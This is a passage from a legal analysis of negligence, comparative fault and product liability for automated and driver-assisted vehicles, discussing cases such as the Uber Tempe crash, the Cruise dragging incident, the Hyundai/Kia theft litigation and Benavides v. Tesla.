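The doctrine gives odd results when a machine detects and reacts to hazards faster than a person. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 90 feet ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. With hard braking on a dry road, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking needs about 110 feet to stop, and would hit her at around 20 mph. A car that starts braking after half a second needs only about 66 feet, so it could avoid her when a human driver could not. If its software fails to brake in time, a Virginia pedestrian who would have recovered nothing from a human driver might receive full compensation, because the car could react faster than a person. She would still have to prove that the failure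 was careless, and that depends on whose abilities set the standard.

A driverless car's log would help the pedestrian's case. A human driver can say that he never saw her, but the log records when the car's sensors detected her and what the software did next. Courts have yet to settle whether such detection amounts to knowledge, a question that would matter most in Alabama. For example, the software might have tracked an object for several seconds without ever recognising it as a person.

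Timing is also a difficulty, because the taxi company made its mistake when it released slow software, well before the pedestrian stepped out. On the day, the taxi may have done everything it could. In *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* (1916), a cart drove onto a level crossing without anyone aboard looking. The driver of an approaching electric railcar braked but could not stop, because the company had sent it out with bad brakes. The judges held the company liable because its earlier carelessness had deprived it of the chance to stop. Slow software is a lot like bad brakes, but American courts have generally been reluctant to apply the doctrine to carelessness that came before the victim was in danger. A company in Virginia could therefore argue that its taxi had no last clear chance to avoid the pedestrian.

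### Which driver to compare the machine with

In negligence cases, courts compare a human driver with a reasonable person, meaning someone sober who is paying attention. If they held a driverless car to the same standard, the company would not be liable in the 90-foot example, because no reasonable person could have stopped in time.

Regulators phrase the standard slightly differently. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2026 a United Nations forum, with support from the United States, China, Japan, the European Union and others, adopted rules that require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). An earlier draft used the phrase "competent and careful human driver" and also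 required freedom from unreasonable safety risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). These rules govern which vehicles may go on the road, not who pays after a crash, though a court might treat them as evidence of what care is reasonable.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of the research, interprets "careful" as noticing risks in good time and "competent" as having excellent driving ability, which shows best in critical situations. A driver can be competent without being careful, for example by driving too fast past a school and then braking expertly.

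There is no settled way to measure whether a driver is careful or competent. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the careful and competent driver a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and doesn't presume that any one method is better than the others. Another regulatory test forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) points out that someone must first show which collisions those are, and that researchers are still working out what a safe and competent person could prevent. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticised virtual tests of automated cars for concentrating on avoiding collisions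 and not matching what regulators ask for.

A court could instead judge the machine by what it was able to do. American law already does something similar with people. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, unusual skill or knowledge is one of the circumstances that count in judging whether someone took reasonable care, so a driver trained in emergency braking should use that training. The best argument for treating machines the same way is that courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the danger, and if a car can already detect a pedestrian and stop for her, expecting it to do so adds very little burden. Her injuries are no less serious because a driver with slower reactions would also have hit her.

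The best argument against judging an AI by its own ability is that this rule would penalize the maker of the better machine. Suppose two companies' cars, both traveling at 30 mph, meet the same pedestrian 90 feet ahead. The first company's car normally starts braking after half a second and can stop in time, but on one occasion a fault delays it and it hits her. The second company's car always takes 1.2 seconds to start braking, needs about 97 feet to stop, and hits her every time. Only the first company would pay, because the second company's car never performs below its own ability. Hindsight adds to the problem, since engineers can nearly always find some change that would have prevented a particular crash. If finding such a change were enough for liability, AI companies would in effect pay regardless of fault, and that policy needs its own justification.

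This objection is much stronger against demanding abilities the car never had than against expecting it to use the ones it has. It also overlooks product liability. The slower car's maker could still face a design-defect claim, because a rival's car on the same streets would be good evidence that a safer design was feasible. A sensible approach would treat the standard of a careful and competent human as a minimum, then ask whether something better was available at a reasonable cost. More caution has drawbacks, since a car that brakes for every person standing near a kerb would hold up traffic and risk rear-end crashes.

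### What the fatal-crash reconstructions show

The difference between these standards matters only if machines can avoid crashes that careful people can't. Most of the evidence on this comes from Waymo's own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, began with every fatal crash there from 2008 to 2017. They kept 72 that suited the company's operating area and ran 91 simulations, because some crashes involved two cars.

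| Driver the software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash made less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The first row mostly shows that software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane does not cause the crashes that come from running lights or leaving the lane. The second row is more relevant to the care owed to people who break rules. In ten of its simulations, the software had to respond to a pedestrian, and it avoided hitting the pedestrian in all ten. Nine of those pedestrians were crossing without the right of way. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle rear-ended the car.

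Scanlon and colleagues also found that in 20 of the 32 crashes the software avoided (62.5%), it never needed to brake or steer hard. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes one such case, in which the simulated car had a green light but slowed down because it predicted that a speeding car would run the red. The software did not rely on the other driver to obey the rules, although the law would have let it do so up to a point.

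The company later compared its software with NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, which is more consistently attentive than any real driver. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested the model in the 16 simulations where the software had needed to brake or steer urgently. The software avoided 12 crashes and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while the model avoided ten and removed 84%.

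Judging the software by its own ability instead of an attentive human's would therefore have changed whether the car crashed in only two of these 16 emergencies, although the software would have reduced the injury risk in all of them. Sixteen cases are too few for a firm estimate. Still, the larger gain came from the 20 crashes that the software avoided before they became emergencies, and an attentive human might have avoided many of those too.

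The NIEON comparison tests how well Waymo's software responds to an emergency. It cannot test whether more careful driving could have prevented the emergency, because Scanlon and colleagues gave the model human the same speed and position that the software had chosen beforehand. If the software had been going too fast for the conditions, the model human would have been too.

These studies are also old. The 2026 publication is a journal-style version of a paper Waymo released in 2022, and the software has changed a lot since then. The original simulations relied on police reports, gave each crash a single outcome without allowing for uncertainty, and left out roads with speed limits above 45 mph. The researchers warned against using the simulations as a full estimate of safety.

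### Tempe: a design that left out jaywalkers

Software that reacted no faster than a person could have prevented the best-known fatal crash of an automated car. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo testing Uber's automated driving system hit and killed her at about 39 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise, but she was looking at her phone.

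The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held back the brakes for one second because Uber had added a delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms.

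Jaywalking is common on city streets, so Lord Uthwatt's remark about the usual forms of folly clearly applies. A company can reasonably assume that most pedestrians will use crosswalks, but it can't design a car as though all of them will. The right to rely on others to follow the rules would not have helped Uber once the sensors had detected someone in the road.

All the candidate standards lead to the same answer here. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or to hit her less hard, so the car did worse than a reasonable human would have. It also did worse than the vehicle could have, because Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its test system was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations. If Tempe had been in a state with the last clear chance rule, Herzberg's family could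 have pointed to the 5.6 seconds between the system first detecting her and the crash. Uber could have replied that its system had not identified her as a person, though only because the company had designed it that way.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks, so no jury divided the fault.

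### Santa Monica: fast braking near a school

The choice of standard matters much more in a crash where the software reacted quickly. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph stretch.

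Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car did better than a reasonable person could have once she appeared.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks Waymo's comparison starts too late because its model human reacts to a child who has already appeared. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the school, the hour and the parked cars before any child was visible. Koopman makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable,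 but a careful driver who had seen someone park in a busy street might have slowed down or moved over.

Waymo's figures roughly show how much the car's earlier speed mattered. Braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop it from about 16 mph over the same distance. If the Waymo had been in the same place but travelling at 15 mph, it would probably have stopped just short of the girl. This makes it hard to describe the crash as physically unavoidable, but it does not prove negligence, because 17 mph was well under the limit and a difference of 2 mph is easy to call for in hindsight.

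NHTSA is also investigating whether the car used "appropriate caution". Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the inquiry five days after the crash, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The company's own crash report included little of this. The public version, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes a pedestrian emerging from behind an SUV and mentions neither the child's age nor a school. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

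A court would probably not let Waymo rely much on the right to expect others to follow the rules. Children dart into the road near schools often enough that drivers should expect it, and the speed limit does not settle what care was reasonable. In Germany, the driver would have to rule out danger to children by slowing down and being ready to brake. Judging the car by its own abilities could also count against Waymo, even though the braking was excellent. The car can use its maps and clock to tell when it is near a school at opening time, and it had stopped at the school moments before.

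The girl's fault would probably matter less than an adult's. A California jury would compare her conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, and might give her a small share of the fault or none. German law generally does not hold children under ten responsible for accidents with motor vehicles, so her crossing would not have reduced her compensation.

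In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a "Reference Driver", developed with the Dutch university TU Delft, which it says can represent how a careful person anticipates a risk and avoids the emergency. Waymo's earlier comparison left this out. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an early version of the research, tested the underlying model in three kinds of scenario and concentrated on how people respond to sudden dangers, so it offers limited evidence about how a careful person drives past a school at drop-off time. Waymo did not report what the Reference Driver would have done in Santa Monica, and that result would be more useful to a jury than the 14 mph figure.

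## When someone else's wrongdoing ends responsibility

A careless company may still avoid paying if it can show that someone else's later act was a superseding cause, which ends an earlier wrongdoer's legal responsibility for the harm. In the driverless-taxi case, a company that is 30% at fault owes the pedestrian either $30,000 or $80,000 in most states. If a judge rules that the motorist's running the red light superseded the company's carelessness, the company owes her nothing in any state, whatever share of fault a jury might have given it.

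### The risks that made the conduct careless

Older American courts often looked for one final cause of an injury and excused everyone whose conduct had contributed earlier. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of a train driver who neglects to sound the horn at a level crossing. A careless motorist then pushes another car onto the tracks, and the train hits it. Courts taking the older approach would blame only the motorist, even if the horn would have saved the person in the car that was hit.

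The Restatement (Third) of Torts rejects that approach. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else, including the victim. Under section 34, when an independent act also helps to cause an injury, a defendant is liable only for "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". A court therefore has to decide whether the injury resulted from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Train drivers sound the horn to protect people on the track, however they got there, so the railway would share the liability and a jury would divide it.

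The taxi company's argument fails the same test. Slow software is dangerous largely because other road users do things they shouldn't, and running a red light is one of the most common.

Careless acts by others seldom break the chain of causation, because they happen so often that many precautions exist to cope with them. Deliberate crimes are rarer and usually have less to do with the danger the defendant created. In another of Goldberg and Zipursky's examples, a manufacturing defect makes a car stall on the tracks, and a train driver in a rage runs it down on purpose. The carmaker is not liable, because under section 34 the driver's malice is as unpredictable as a sinkhole swallowing the car.

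A crime does not end a defendant's responsibility if the defendant should have guarded against that crime. Suppose the taxi's slow software causes a minor collision, and a stranger robs the passenger while she waits on the pavement. She would not have been there without the collision, but robbery isn't one of the risks that make slow software careless. However, if the company knew that thieves were climbing into its stopped taxis and left the doors unlocked, it could hardly call the next robbery a superseding cause. Open Casebook traces this exception to the Restatement (Second), and says the newer version drops the word "superseding" but reaches much the same conclusions.

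Goldberg and Zipursky think the newer version changes more than that. They argue it makes companies liable for merely enabling someone else's wrong, which courts have often refused to do. One federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after terrorists used its product in a bomb. An Illinois court rejected a claim against someone who had co-signed a driver's car loan, even assuming the co-signer knew the driver tended to be careless. Goldberg and Zipursky also object that the test sends juries many cases that judges used to dismiss. Their criticism matters for any product that strangers can use to commit crimes, including an AI agent that follows instructions an attacker has planted in a web page.

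### The Cruise crash: the impact and the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. According to Luu's notes on the investigation that Cruise commissioned, the car stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

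A fair division of fault has to treat the robotaxi's first impact and the dragging separately. Under the Restatement's volume on apportionment, a court separates the injuries by cause where the evidence allows, then assigns shares of fault for each injury.

The hit-and-run driver would probably bear most or all of the fault for the robotaxi's first impact with the woman. He put her in its path, and it braked hard, as a careful driver would have at that point. Cruise might still deserve a share of the fault if a careful driver would have seen the danger to her earlier and slowed down. It would owe nothing for the injuries from his car, because its robotaxi did not cause them.

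Cruise would bear much more of the fault for the dragging. The engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors behind it, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her and miscalculated its own position, so it drove on instead of making an emergency stop. A human driver who had just hit someone would be expected to stay put until that person was safe.

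Cruise could argue that the hit-and-run superseded any earlier mistake in the software's design. That argument would probably fail, because moving off after a collision risks injuring someone under the car, no matter who knocked them down. The hit-and-run driver could argue that the robotaxi's second movement ended his responsibility. His argument would be a little stronger, since few drivers would move off with a person underneath. It would probably fail too, because anyone who knocks a pedestrian into traffic should expect other vehicles to injure them further.

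Dividing fault separately for each injury can change how much a company owes, as some invented figures show. Suppose the robotaxi's first impact caused $200,000 in losses and the dragging caused $600,000. If a jury put Cruise's fault at 10% for the first and 90% for the second, Cruise would owe $560,000 under several liability. A jury that considered the whole $800,000 together might give more weight to the other driver having started everything. If it put Cruise's fault at 40%, the company would owe only $320,000. When doctors cannot tell which impact caused which injury, a single division may be unavoidable.

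Cruise's share of the fault for the first impact would matter even if it were small. California makes any defendant at fault liable for all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of her pain and suffering. With the other driver gone, Cruise would have had to pay every medical bill from that impact even if it were only 10% at fault.

Separating the injuries also requires knowing that there were two, because anyone who knew only about the first impact would have blamed the hit-and-run driver for almost everything. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. Cruise settled with the woman in 2024, reportedly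 for between $8 million and $12 million, so no jury divided the fault.

### Passengers who open doors

A Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, made nearly the opposite mistake in November 2025. A teenage passenger opened the door while the car was travelling at 35 mph and got out before it stopped. According to Understanding AI, the car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. His foot was not broken.

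The teenager would bear most of the fault for the first injury, but that would not bar a claim in Arizona, which applies pure comparative negligence. He could argue that the door should not have opened at that speed, since it is foreseeable that a young passenger might try to open it. Waymo could answer that locking passengers in would be dangerous in a fire.

Waymo would have a weaker defence for the eight-minute delay. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made the software more cautious about moving after a collision because of the Cruise crash. Such caution is usually right, but a human driver would have got out, seen the trapped foot and moved the car or called for help. A company that removes the driver needs another way to find out what is under the wheels. Waymo's share of the fault for the delay could therefore be high, though the delay may have caused little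 loss.

Passengers also injure people outside the car by opening doors into their path. In the earlier review of 45 serious Waymo crashes, Understanding AI found three in which a passenger's door hit a passing bicycle or scooter. Two of these were among the seven crashes that caused significant injuries. None of the three involved a driving error by the software, so they don't appear in counts of driving mistakes.

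The passenger is careless in such a case, but the company may be too, since it chooses where the car stops and whether to warn people who are getting out. Stopping a robotaxi beside a stream of cyclists is careless precisely because a passenger might open a door into one of them. Waymo's cars have a "safe exit" feature that alerts passengers to approaching traffic, but the chime may not always be loud enough, and one user complained that the message sounded like the car's routine announcements. A jury might reasonably give Waymo a larger share of the fault if the alert failed than if the passenger heard it and opened the door anyway.

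A cyclist sued Waymo in June 2025 over an incident that February, alleging that the car was illegally parked and that its passengers had heard no alert. Waymo denied the claim. Uber settled a similar lawsuit in 2023 for an undisclosed sum, which Understanding AI says was probably more than $1 million. A human was driving in Uber's case, so a company can face these claims whether or not the car drives itself.

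### Hyundai and Kia: thefts that a design invited

The clearest recent test of whether a manufacturer is responsible for other people's crimes involves cars with no AI driver. From 2011 to 2022, Hyundai and Kia sold 25 models in the United States without engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key. In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit summarises allegations by 17 cities and towns that a thief could break a window, remove a plastic cover under the steering column and turn the ignition switch with a USB connector, often in less than a minute. Teenagers began posting videos of the method in late 2020, and thefts soared.

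An immobiliser cost about $170. By 2015, 96% of other manufacturers' cars had one, compared with 26% of Hyundais and Kias, according to the complaints in the Sixth Circuit's *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc.* (2025). The companies fitted them as standard to the same models in Canada, which makes it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical.

An immobiliser exists to prevent theft, so the companies would struggle to call a theft a superseding cause of losing the car. The *Moshi* case raised a harder question, because the victims were people whom thieves had hit with stolen cars. An unlicensed 15-year-old fleeing from police in a stolen Kia killed Matthew Moshi, and a 16-year-old joyriding in a stolen Hyundai badly injured Donald Strench. Both crashes led to claims in Ohio, which a federal trial court dismissed.

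The trial court relied on two Ohio Supreme Court decisions, from 1964 and 1985, in which the judges held that owners who leave their keys in the car are not liable for a thief's bad driving. The plaintiff in the second case had statistics showing that stolen cars often crash, but the judges did not want to make every careless owner an insurer against whatever a thief might do.

In September 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, voted two to one to revive the design-defect and failure-to-warn claims. It held that courts must judge foreseeability from the perspective of a manufacturer, which must be an expert in its own product, rather than an ordinary owner. A 1968 federal anti-theft standard already aimed to reduce crashes in stolen cars, and regulators had cited evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars were involved in accidents. Crashes by thieves could therefore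 be among the hazards that made the cars defective.

The companies argued that nobody could have predicted a social-media craze for stealing their cars. The court gave the craze no weight for either side on the design claims. The craze began years after the companies built the cars, so it could not show what they should have known at the time. But the claims did not require the companies to have foreseen exactly how the thefts would happen, and thefts had started to surge before the craze began.

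Judge Eric Murphy, who dissented on these claims, read the Ohio decisions as a policy against holding people liable for a thief's driving, even if they could have foreseen it. He also thought a federal court should leave such an expansion of state law to Ohio's judges. An earlier court had taken a similar view in a nearly identical case, *Fox v. Kia*, calling the theft and reckless driving "an intervening, superseding cause that breaks the chain of causation" (quoted in *Kia Theft Lawsuit Appeal Successful in Matthew Moshi Case*).

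Murphy has a fair point about the 1985 decision, which did not dispute that stolen cars crash more often. But the majority had a good answer to the worry about turning defendants into insurers. When Ohio decided those cases, it applied joint and several liability, so an owner who had left a key in the ignition could owe the victim's entire loss. Ohio changed its rules in 2003 to let juries divide damages in injury cases. If a jury found the thief 80% at fault and Kia 20% at fault for a $1 million loss, Kia would owe $200,000 under several liability. Letting the claim proceed is less drastic when the thief's crime can reduce what Kia owes. The ruling let the victims try to prove that the cars were defective, but did not find that they were.

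The cities sued for the cost of policing the thefts and their aftermath. Before they could argue causation, they had to show that the companies owed them a duty of care, which the companies denied. The trial judge allowed the claims, reasoning that the burden of fitting anti-theft devices was slight compared with the harm. The Ninth Circuit asked New York's highest court to decide whether the companies owed a duty to the five New York municipalities. In 2001, that court had refused to impose a duty on gun makers over how they marketed and distributed handguns, partly because there were so many possible claimants. The Ninth Circuit thought the car cases might differ because the gun victims had not alleged any defect in the guns.

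The New York Court of Appeals accepted the question in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025) on the same day as the *Moshi* ruling, but never answered it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had urged the court to reject a duty based solely on foreseeability, lists the case as settled on 3 April 2026. New York therefore still has no ruling on whether a manufacturer owes cities this kind of duty.

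Most of the other disputes have ended in settlements too. In December 2025 the companies agreed with state attorneys general to fit a zinc sleeve that protects the ignition. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, said the crisis "started in a boardroom, traveled through the internet" and ended in tragedy. He appeared with a man whose car had been stolen nine times, seven of them after an earlier software fix (Fortune, 2025). A month later the Ninth Circuit upheld a $145 million settlement with car owners (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*).

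About 200 insurers are still trying to recover what they paid to policyholders. Santiago (2026) reports in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* that the Ninth Circuit revived their claims against the South Korean parent companies on 14 September 2026. The ruling concerned only whether a California court could hear the claims, and the Ninth Circuit sent part of that question back to the trial judge.

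## Users who ignore warnings or evade safeguards

The thieves in the Hyundai and Kia cases were strangers to the carmakers, but AI companies more often blame their own customers, such as a car owner who stopped watching the road or a chatbot user who got around a safeguard. Blaming the customer clears a company completely only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen the violation, and courts expect companies to foresee many violations.

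### Foreseeable and unforeseeable misuse

Misuse is the use of a product in a way its maker did not intend. Makers have to plan for some of it. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under someone changing a light bulb may be defective even though its maker meant it for sitting. Someone who uses the same chair to hold up a car probably has no claim if it breaks.

Foreseeable misuse is wrong use that a maker should expect and design or warn for. It does not defeat a claim, but if the user was careless, most states let the jury assign the user a share of the fault. California has divided fault this way in product cases since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), in which a driver died when a crash threw him out of his car. His family blamed the door latch, and General Motors replied that he had been drinking and had not worn his seat belt. The state's highest court held that a jury could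 weigh a driver's carelessness against a defect.

Unforeseeable misuse can defeat a user's claim, much as a superseding cause does. Under California's model jury instruction, misuse does this if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. On a $100,000 loss in California, a user who was 30% at fault for a foreseeable misuse collects $70,000, while a user whose misuse meets that test collects nothing.

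Companies often answer that they warned against the misuse. A warning helps, but under the Restatement's volume on product liability it is no substitute for a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted, because some users will always miss or ignore a warning.

### What a breach of the terms of use proves

AI companies forbid many dangerous uses in their terms of use, but breaking those terms is weaker evidence of fault than breaking a traffic law. The presumption of negligence per se applies to violations of statutes, ordinances and regulations, and a company cannot create that presumption by contract. A breach shows that the user knowingly took a risk only if the user had read the rule and understood the danger, and few people read terms of use.

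A ban can also hurt the company that wrote it, because forbidding a use shows that the company had thought of it. The company will then struggle to call the use unforeseeable, and jurors may wonder why it relied on a rule when it could have changed the product.

A company's terms of use are weakest against people who never properly agreed to them. In California, people under 18 can cancel most of their contracts, and a stranger whom the user injures has no contract with the company at all. Many companies also use their terms to limit the damages they can owe, but American courts generally refuse to enforce such limits when a defective new product has physically injured someone.

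### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot tested the misuse argument in a case where the driver had behaved very badly. Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steers and controls the car's speed, but a human has to watch the road.

Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee dropped his phone while driving his Model S and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

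McGee admitted that he had been looking down, speeding and ignoring traffic signals. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. He settled with Angulo and Benavides's family before the trial, leaving Tesla as the only defendant.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed the car to allow for drivers like McGee. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they said the car should have had geofencing to stop him from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also claimed that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, they objected to the name "Autopilot" as well, because it suggests that the car can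 do more than it can.

In August 2025 the jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee, 33% on Tesla and none on the two victims. McGee had settled and left the case, but Florida allows jurors to assign a share of the fault to someone who has done so.

Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* reports a total verdict of $329 million. Of that, $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. The other $129 million was compensation, of which Tesla owes only its 33% share because Florida applies several liability. Insurance Journal gives Tesla's share for each claimant, and dividing those figures by 33% gives each claimant's approximate full compensation.

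| Claimant | Full compensation | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.0 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.0 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Both | $129.0 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

Punitive damages depend on the defendant's own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. Tesla therefore owes $242.6 million, made up of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In a state with joint and several liability, it could have owed the full $129 million in compensation, less some credit for McGee's settlement. Blaming the driver may therefore have saved Tesla as much as $86.4 million.

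### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

The Chamber and other business groups support Tesla. The Chamber's brief does not depend on showing that nobody could have foreseen a distracted driver, which would be hard to show. Both of Florida's tests for a defective design take foreseeable misuse into account. One is whether the product was as safe as ordinary buyers would expect, both in normal use and in any other use the maker should have foreseen. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks.

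The Chamber argues that Tesla passes both tests. Ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to track their eyes or limit where they could use a feature, and Florida law judges a product by what was known when it was made. The Chamber writes that a reasonably safe product "does not become unsafe simply because it can be misused". It also warns that if adding one safety technology obliges a company to add more, companies will stop adding them.

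General Motors' rival system, Super Cruise, weakens the point about 2019. It had been on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways, and used a camera to check the driver's attention. One rival does not establish an industry custom, but it is good evidence that two of the three designs were feasible. The Chamber has a better case against the third, because a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily and may be hit from behind.

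Tesla's best argument about causation is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. The Chamber says that buyers would not expect a car to take back control from a driver who is steering and accelerating. The plaintiffs answer that McGee looked away because he trusted the car, as he testified. If Autopilot had refused to switch on, he might still have dropped his phone, but he would have had more reason to watch the road.

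In June 2026, a family sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that had hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, as Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Better monitoring of the driver's eyes might have made no difference. The family may need to show that a safer car would have resisted the driver's command, a different claim from the one in *Benavides*.

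The Chamber calls it nonsensical to make a company warn drivers of a danger as obvious as distraction. Everyone knows that looking away from the road is dangerous in an ordinary car. How far a car with Autopilot on will protect a driver who looks away is much less obvious, and the name does not make it clearer.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the rest of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Florida law rules them out when a company met industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. But the Miami trial included suggestions that Tesla had deleted crash data, and the plaintiffs stressed its record of earlier crashes and exaggerated claims.

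Compliance with industry standards is a serious defence to punitive damages. The jury's finding that the driver was 67% at fault is a weak defence, because a fault share only compares the two parties. A reckless company can end up with a third of the blame because the driver was even more reckless.

The shares of fault could still affect the size of the award. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel it or cut it to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). If the court applies that limit, the result depends on whether it counts compensation before or after subtracting the driver's share. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million is about $128 million, which would cut the award by $72 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which is more than the award, so the limit would not reduce it.

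### When the inattentive driver is the victim

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette University Law School. If McGee had been hurt and had sued Tesla, the same 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states, which bar recovery at either 50% or 51%. On a $1 million loss, he would have collected $330,000 under pure comparative negligence, which Florida still applied at the time of the crash, but he would collect nothing under Florida's current rule.

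A single crash can injure both an inattentive driver and a passenger who is not at fault. In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine blocking a lane of a California freeway, as the technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026). The crash killed the driver, Genesis Mendoza, and seriously injured his brother Caleb, who was in the passenger seat. A jury would have reduced any award for Genesis's death by his share of the fault. Caleb had no duty to watch the road, so his brother's inattention would not have counted as Caleb's fault, though it could have limited how much Tesla had to pay for his pain and suffering.

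The judge in that case, Vince Chhabria, found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a fraud claim go ahead. Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum before trial. In a state with a modified rule, Tesla would have owed nothing for the driver's death if a jury had put most of the fault on him. Makers of driver-assistance systems therefore face their largest payouts when an inattentive driver hurts someone else, although the people killed are most often the drivers.

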